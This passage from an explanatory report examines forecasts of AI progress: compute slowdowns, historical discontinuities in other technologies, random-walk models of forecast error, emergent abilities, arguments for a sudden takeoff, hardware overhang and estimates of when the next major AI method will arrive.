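The evidence for that second step is thin. Nouns are a crude measure of ideas, and AI companies no longer publish much of their best work. AI's growth from 40% to 55% of computer science papers probably explains part of the narrowing. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) reports a similar convergence in computer science but almost no change in the variety of topics in physics and mathematics. Converging on a shared method can also be efficient while that method is still improving. Measured AI capabilities began improving faster in 2024, seven years after the narrowing began, so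 any harm to future methods has yet to appear in the performance data.

### What forecasters expect from a slowdown

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that the growth of laboratories' compute would soon slow because larger projects take longer to build. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase at once. They prefer to pay for perhaps ten times as much, see what the new models earn, and then decide again. The wait between decisions grows with the size of the project:

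| Investment in compute | What the laboratory needs | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Its own chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre and power plant | 2–3 years |
| $300 billion | A new chip factory | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in spending adds about a year to the wait for new data centres. OpenAI's compute was then worth more than $15 billion and growing about 2.2-fold a year, which would have given it a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI expected longer waits to delay that until around 2035. The waits could turn out shorter, since xAI built its first large data centre in 122 days. The forecast slowdown is hard to see so far, because the biggest technology companies planned to spend about 80% more in 2026 than in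 2025.

Epoch AI also expected laboratories to keep training runs growing at the old rate for another year or two by moving compute from other uses. Experiments would probably lose some compute, since they take most of the research compute. They could then stop growing in number and size while the largest training runs kept growing as before. If new ideas need compute, software progress would slow before the growth of training runs did.

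*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which investment in compute also drives software progress, so METR's time horizon grows in proportion to the growth of compute. Using OpenAI's compute projections, the paper estimates that AI systems would reach a one-month horizon at 80% reliability about seven years later than a straight extrapolation suggests.

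The size of the effect depends on how much research needs compute. The rough calculation in the table below starts from compute growth of 5× a year, software progress of 3× a year and METR's long-run time-horizon doubling time of 196 days. It assumes that the growth of training and experiment compute halves on a logarithmic scale, to about 2.2× a year, and that the time horizon follows effective compute.

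| Case | Software progress per year | Time horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 3.0× | 196 days |
| Slowdown, and ideas don't need compute | 3.0× | 279 days |
| Slowdown, with Greenblatt's formula and steady growth in labour | 2.3× | 320 days |
| Slowdown, and software slows in proportion | 1.7× | 392 days |

Strict proportionality between AI progress and compute growth already looks doubtful. METR's doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete fell to around 100 days after 2024 without a matching increase in the growth of training compute. Rapid growth in experiment or reinforcement learning compute might explain this, but companies publish too little about either to tell.

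On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6% of the delay. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic can continue smaller-scale research during the delay and use any better methods it finds in the later run. The estimate is a model's output rather than a measurement, and a short delay at one company is weak evidence of what several years of slower spending across the industry would do.

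### What to measure if spending slows

Tracking the time horizon would be a slow way to find out who is right. In the table, the horizons in the two extreme slowdown cases differ by less than a third after one year and by a factor of two only after about three years. METR's uncertainty for a single model is often as large as a factor of two.

A better measure is the training compute needed to reach a fixed ECI score, tracked at several budgets while experiment compute grows slowly across the industry. The slower growth would have to affect most companies, since otherwise the constrained ones could copy the rest, as DeepSeek did. If ideas come mainly from researchers, the compute needed should keep falling at about the old rate. If they depend mainly on spending, the fall should slow within a year or two. If the important methods depend on scale, gains on the largest runs should slow most,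 and gains on small runs might speed up as researchers turned to them.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could already test how much research depends on having both labour and compute by giving teams random amounts of each, using AI agents in place of some people to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either alone would help little but doubling both would help a lot, a shortage of either would strongly limit progress. The answers would still be opinions, so companies would need to check at least a few by changing a team's budget and seeing what happened.

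## Can sudden jumps be predicted?

A jump above the trend might come without warning, whereas a slowdown in spending would come with some, because companies announce their budgets in advance. Researchers have tried to judge the risk of a jump by counting how often other technologies jumped and by measuring how far they usually strayed from their trends.

### How often other technologies jumped

AI Impacts, the group that looked for jumps in accelerator energy, searched 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the price of books. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) explains that staff gathered candidates from their own knowledge, online searches and public suggestions, found a measure with historical records for each, and calculated how many years early each new record had arrived. For example, if a record stood at 600 units, had been rising by 2 a year, and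 reached 800 five years later, the extra 200 units would equal 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of ten years or more. Twelve, or 32%, had a jump of more than a century that also stood out clearly from the past trend. Ten events caused these large jumps.

| Event | Measure | Jump, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
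| SS *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
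| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | About 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, a ceramic, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

The 32% is an upper limit for technology in general, because AI Impacts staff searched for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* looks at 50 technologies picked more or less at random, and 12 of them (24%) appear to have had a big jump. If a third of those passed checks as strict as AI Impacts', the figure would be 8%, and the author suspects that even this is too high.

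The size of a jump also depends on which curve the researcher draws through the earlier data. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of warships. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and on a curve that allows for this, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early.

### What the jumps had in common

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines the circumstances of each jump. Chemical explosives took about a thousand years to improve from half to twice the strength of TNT by weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. They used a kind of energy that physicists had only just discovered, and a weak version was not possible because a chain reaction needs a minimum mass of material. As soon as people understood that such a bomb was possible, it was worth pursuing on a huge scale. The new method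 therefore came with a very large budget, about $23 billion in 2018 dollars from the US government.

Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, also improved suddenly after a surprise in basic science. Their highest working temperature had been rising by about 0.4 degrees a year, and physicists thought a 1957 theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero). In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at around that limit. A year later, a related material worked above 90 kelvin, with no comparable increase in spending.

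Two cases can't establish that new science causes jumps, and Grace is cautious about the link. She counts about 70 discoveries of similar importance in the twentieth century, and the project found no jump from most of them. Penicillin, for example, did not lead to a jump in progress against syphilis deaths. Nuclear weapons brought a jump in explosive strength but did not clearly make explosions cheaper.

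Several other jumps happened because a steadily improving technology became able to do the measured task for the first time. Aeroplanes were getting faster every year, but they could not hold the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When they managed this in 1919, they were four times as fast as the best ocean liners. A missile has no power for most of its flight, so it has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the ocean at all, while the fastest plane on the list flew at 288 knots. Grace points out that anyone following the speed of rockets could have forecast this jump, because rockets were improving faster than planes and the distance determined the speed at which they would enter the record.

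Jumps were also more common in qualities that were not the technology's main purpose. "Product features", such as the size of a ship, had 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for everything else. For example, Germany built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away, and its shells reached an altitude of 25 miles as a side effect. AI capability is closer to what developers are paying for, so jumps in it should be rarer than in AI Impacts' full list.

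The few AI trends in the survey were smooth. Chess programs never got ten years ahead of their trend between 1984 and 2018, and the biggest departure Grace noticed was about four years. AlexNet was only a few years ahead, though that trend rests on just two earlier years of contest results. Neither result is very reassuring, because on a fast trend even a very large jump can amount to less than ten years of progress. At METR's long-run growth of 3.6× a year, a model would need a time horizon about 370,000 times the expected one to be ten years early. Even a two-year jump, to 13 times the expected horizon, would be a shock.

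A sudden jump may be a reason to expect more fast progress rather than a return to the old pace. Growth rates changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 discovery, the superconducting temperature record rose by 5.7 degrees a year, 14 times the earlier rate. Reasoning models followed a similar pattern on a much smaller scale, with a modest jump and then a steeper slope. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking.

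### Trends as random walks

A different approach is to measure ordinary forecast errors, without picking out dramatic cases. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of the cost in year t, then

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t),

where μ is the drift, the average change per year, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. Shocks are permanent in this model. After an unusually good year, the next year's progress starts from the new, lower cost, whereas an analyst who draws a straight line through the data expects the cost to drift back to it.

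Suppose a forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead. The forecast goes wrong for two reasons. New shocks accumulate, which adds τ × K² to the expected squared error. The estimate of μ is also slightly off, by a typical K/√m, and the forecaster repeats that mistake every year, which adds τ² × K²/m. Together,

expected squared error = K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

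The fraction in the middle corrects for K also being an estimate. The forecast error grows with the square root of time at short horizons, where the shocks dominate, and in proportion to time at long horizons, where the error in the estimated drift dominates.

Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, including solar panels, transistors and many chemicals. They put themselves at past dates, forecast up to 20 years ahead, and compared more than 6,000 forecasts with what happened. Squared errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts but were about twice as large. Good and bad years tend to run together, so they let part of each shock, θ, carry over into the next year. A value of 0.63 matched the data well. The typical error then becomes

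K × √(A / (1 + θ²)), with A = −2θ + (1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m).

Their example is the price of solar panels, which was $0.82 per watt in 2013. Over the 33 yearly changes on record, the drift was −0.10 a year and K was 0.15. For 2030, 17 years ahead, τ + τ²/m is 25.8, so A is 66.2 and the typical error is 0.15 × √(66.2/1.40) = 1.03. The expected change in the log price is −0.10 × 17 = −1.70, which makes the middle forecast $0.15. For the price to be higher in 2030 than in 2013, the error would have to be 1.65 times the typical one, which has about a 5% chance. Ignoring the carry-over would lower that estimate to about 1%.

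The same calculation for nearer dates gives the other rows.

| Years ahead | Middle forecast per watt | Typical error | Chance that panels cost more than in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.74 | 1.16× | 26% |
| 5 | $0.50 | 1.60× | 14% |
| 10 | $0.30 | 2.07× | 8% |
| 17 | $0.15 | 2.81× | 5% |

The forecast becomes less precise with time, but its direction becomes more certain, because drift accumulates faster than shocks do.

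For solar panels, a typical yearly shock of 0.15 equals a year and a half of progress. A ten-year jump in one year would take a shock of 1.0, nearly seven times the typical size, which should practically never happen. Farmer and Lafond found little sign that extreme errors were more common than the model predicts. This is consistent with AI Impacts' survey, because Farmer and Lafond tracked the cost of ordinary goods, while AI Impacts tracked mostly record feats. Farmer and Lafond's selection also makes the method look slightly more accurate than it is. They dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear power, that had shown no significant improvement over the full record, and a forecaster at an earlier date could not have known which trends would fail. Even so, progress at the longest horizons tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

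Technologies whose costs fell faster also had larger shocks. Among those whose costs fell by 10% a year or more, the fitted relationship implies that a typical yearly shock equals roughly nine months to a year of progress. If AI capability is as noisy as these costs, the ten-month gain that came with the first reasoning models was a shock of ordinary size. AI's short record also makes forecasts less accurate. For equally noisy trends, a forecast seven years ahead has a typical error about 1.5 times as large when it is based on seven years of data as when it is based on 33.

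### Emergent abilities

Language models could improve suddenly if some abilities appear only above a certain size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues listed many tasks on which small models did no better than guessing and larger ones suddenly succeeded. The small models' results did not indicate that larger ones would succeed.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the jumps came from how answers were scored. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer was to the correct one, its scores improved smoothly.

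The current view is that all-or-nothing scoring explains many of the jumps but probably not all of them. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found tasks on which models stayed at chance level until their pretraining loss fell below a certain point, even with smooth scoring.

A jump caused by scoring can still be real for users, since a program with one wrong line may be worthless. Forecasters can use a smoother measure, such as accuracy per step, to predict the jump. For example, a model needs 97.7% accuracy per step to complete a 30-step task in half its attempts, and the trend in per-step accuracy gives a rough date for reaching that level. This method works only for tasks that someone has thought to measure, and nobody has a good way to list the others in advance.

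### What each position predicts

If AI advances through a succession of methods, its progress should resemble a random walk. A long record of progress gives the average slope and a reasonable margin of error, but not when the next method will arrive. In the replacement model, performance stays close to a straight line as long as each new method arrives on time. The more likely surprise is a late method, which appears as a stall followed by a rapid catch-up.

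If spending drives progress, forecasters can predict the next few years from budgets and construction plans. Surprises should come mainly where a smooth improvement crosses a threshold, as happened with the missile. Other technologies offer a partial test. If spending drives their progress too, forecasts based on inputs should beat forecasts based only on time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared cost forecasts from Wright's law, which links a product's cost to the total number made so far, with forecasts from the general form of Moore's law, which links cost to time. Forecasts from Wright's law were only slightly better, and when one law missed badly, the other usually missed by a similar amount in the same direction.

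The comparison counts less against the spending view than it seems to, because the two laws give the same forecast when production grows at a constant rate. Knowing production improves the forecast only when its growth rate changes. Budgets would therefore be most informative during a slowdown like the one the previous section described.

If the important methods depend on scale, a new one could look worse than the old one in a small test and far better in a large run. Suppose a new method needs five times as much compute as the old one at 10^18 FLOP, but its relative efficiency improves with scale as quickly as the Transformer's did against the LSTM in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. It would catch up at about 6 × 10^19 FLOP. At 10^26 FLOP it would be about 260 times as efficient as the old method, which equals roughly two years of progress if effective compute grows 15-fold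 a year. This is an enormous extrapolation, but it illustrates how a small test could miss a coming jump. A laboratory would reject the method after one small test, but would notice its faster improvement if it trained the method at several sizes.

| | Succession of methods | Scaled spending | Methods that need scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a forecaster can predict | The average rate and a margin of error | The next few years, from budgets and data centres | The gain at large scale, from slopes measured at several smaller ones |
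| What stays unpredictable | When the next method arrives | Which abilities cross a useful threshold | Which neglected method has the steeper slope |
| Typical surprise | A stall, then catch-up | A sudden success on a task that had looked hopeless | A weak method that improves very fast once someone scales it up |
| Early warning | Shrinking gains from the current method | Steady improvement in the steps of a longer task | A new method that closes the gap as runs get larger |

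### The case for a sudden takeoff

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes makes the strongest prediction of a jump. He expects someone to find a new kind of learning algorithm, a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", that is far more powerful than language models and needs very little compute. Progress from a system nobody has heard of to superintelligence, meaning AI that reasons much better than people in nearly every field, would then take zero to two years.

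His evidence that such an algorithm exists is the human brain. Its outer layer, the cortex, consists of about 100 million repeating units with much the same structure, and he thinks it runs roughly one learning algorithm throughout. The design has to fit in the genome and changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people learned to farm, build computers and fly rockets with that one design. Neuroscientists don't know how it works, so an important learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

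Byrnes guesses that one consumer graphics card could both train such a system to human level and run it. The training would take about a thousandth of the compute developers used to train language models in 2022. His guess rests on his view of what the brain computes, which he defends elsewhere. If he is right, almost any research group could train the system, and the chips already in the world could run an enormous number of copies.

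Byrnes also expects it to need little further research, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years to get from the point where people can see its importance to superintelligence. Language models quickly acquire human abilities by imitating human text, but in his view they then struggle to go much further. DeepMind's AlphaZero instead learned chess and Go from scratch by playing against itself. Byrnes argues that getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but going far beyond that level takes very little more.

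Byrnes's low estimate of software progress in language models is part of the same argument. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* contrasts two schools of thought. One holds that researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency possible for a given kind of system, data and hardware. The other expects a long series of improvements that takes thousands of person-years to find. Byrnes estimates that language models gained less than tenfold from improvements to their core algorithm after the Transformer. If so, the first school looks more plausible, and a new method would soon be close to its full power. He considers this weak evidence because it draws an analogy from a single case.

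The weakest step in the argument is from the existence of such an algorithm to the claim that it will be cheap and almost finished when it first looks useful. The genome limits how long the description of the brain can be, but a short description can still be very hard to find, and current chips may run it badly. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs that someone could have made years earlier are rare where there is a lot of money to be made. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. Only the last is both a scientific discovery and a large jump in performance, and turning it into a weapon took one of the biggest projects in history.

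Byrnes's other premise, that language models will never do the work of human researchers, has become harder to defend. He used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that had resisted effort but might still have a simple solution. Levent Alpöge has since released a proof found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in November 2026. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the software that checked the proof, certified it as correct. The proof does not rule out a better AI algorithm, but it makes language models look less like the ordinary research tools Byrnes compares them to. If they help find the new method, other AI systems may already be very capable when it arrives, which would make the jump smaller.

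### Would unused computing power cause a jump?

Scott Alexander argues that laboratories switch methods only when the old one stalls, which partly answers Byrnes. If Alexander is right, the new method takes over at about the level the old one has reached. But this assumes that trying a new method at scale is an expensive risk taken by a few large companies. Byrnes imagines academics publishing small experiments, and a method that runs on one graphics card could overtake the old one even if no laboratory had decided to switch. They disagree mainly about how much compute the next method will need.

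A common objection to pausing AI development is that chips would keep improving during the pause, so progress would leap forward when it ended. In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger describes looking through several hundred graphs of technological progress for historical precedents for a jump caused by such an overhang. He wanted cases where something external, such as a war or a ban, stopped progress while a key input kept improving, and where the technology later caught up with its old trend.

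The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped abruptly in 1939 and did not properly resume until 1963, when a car with a jet engine first broke the record. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft during the war, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. From 1963 the record rose very fast for two years, then stalled again without quite reaching its earlier trend. Few people cared much about the record, and Heninger thinks someone would probably have fitted a jet engine sooner if more people had.

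Commenters on *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considered the US navy between the world wars as another possible case of overhang. But the other great powers' navies did not follow the same pattern, and a navy's size depends mostly on how much its government decides to spend.

Heninger offers reasons why catch-up is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, investors and skilled workers move elsewhere while it lasts, and a ban on AI would reduce demand for the chips that are supposed to keep improving. In nuclear power, for example, few people expect a full catch-up. If the cost trend of the 1960s had continued, reactors would now be about a million times cheaper, but advocates of lighter regulation hope for a factor of ten.

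These reasons apply to a pause imposed from outside, but matter much less in Byrnes's scenario, where a new idea is needed and companies keep buying chips for language models before anyone finds it. Heninger deliberately excluded such cases but describes one. Each generation of fibre-optic cable usually needed one significant design change. The fourth needed three at once, so it came late, and capacity then rose quickly until it was back on the old trend. The delay left room for rapid growth, as Byrnes would expect, but capacity did not rise above its long-run trend. The three changes were improvements to an established product, so the case can't rule out a larger jump from something entirely new.

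### How long until the next big method?

Forecasters can try to estimate when the next major method will arrive without knowing what it will be. Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay on new paradigms does this with Lindy's law, which predicts that a wait will last about as long again as it already has. The Transformer is nine years old, so he expects another invention of that importance in about nine years. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, so the expected wait for an advance of that size is about 16 years. The law also gives a 25% chance that the wait ends within a third of the time already elapsed, which is three years for an advance like the Transformer and about five for one like deep learning. He therefore thinks that people who believe human-level AI needs another such advance should still take seriously the chance that it comes soon.

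The estimate depends heavily on what counts as an equivalent event. Applying the same rule to other landmarks on Alexander's list gives very different waits.

| Most recent comparable advance | Date | 25% chance within | Even chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning at length before answering | 2024 | 8 months | 2 years |
| Training on human feedback | 2022 | 16 months | 4 years |
| Transformer | 2017 | 3 years | 9 years |
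| Modern deep learning | 2010 | 5 years | 16 years |
| Multi-layer networks | 1967 | 20 years | 59 years |

Alexander's list also allows a test of the rule on past dates. In 1976, nine years after multi-layer networks, a forecaster in today's position would have given an even chance of the next landmark by 1985. It came in 2010. A forecaster in 2000 would have given an even chance by 2033, but the wait was only ten years. The rule comes out right over any completed gap, whatever its length, because the next landmark always arrives within the elapsed time for anyone asking in the second half and not for anyone asking in the first. The test therefore can't fail, and it doesn't show which half of the current gap we are in.

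Alexander assumes the present is a random moment in the gap between landmarks. Another simple assumption is that landmarks arrive at a constant average rate, however long it has been since the last one. Multi-layer networks, deep learning and the Transformer arrived over 50 years, an average of 25 years apart. At that rate, the chance of another landmark within three years is 11%, and it reaches 25% after about seven years.

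The constant rate is probably too slow for today, because far more people work on AI than in 1967. If the average gap has fallen to ten years, the chance reaches 25% in just under three years, which is Alexander's figure for the Transformer. He also argues that the growing number of researchers offsets the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, and he thinks the wait will, if anything, be shorter than Lindy's law implies. His range is therefore plausible, but mostly because of his assumptions about research effort. Two gaps between events that he chose with hindsight are too little data to estimate the rate to within a factor of two or three.
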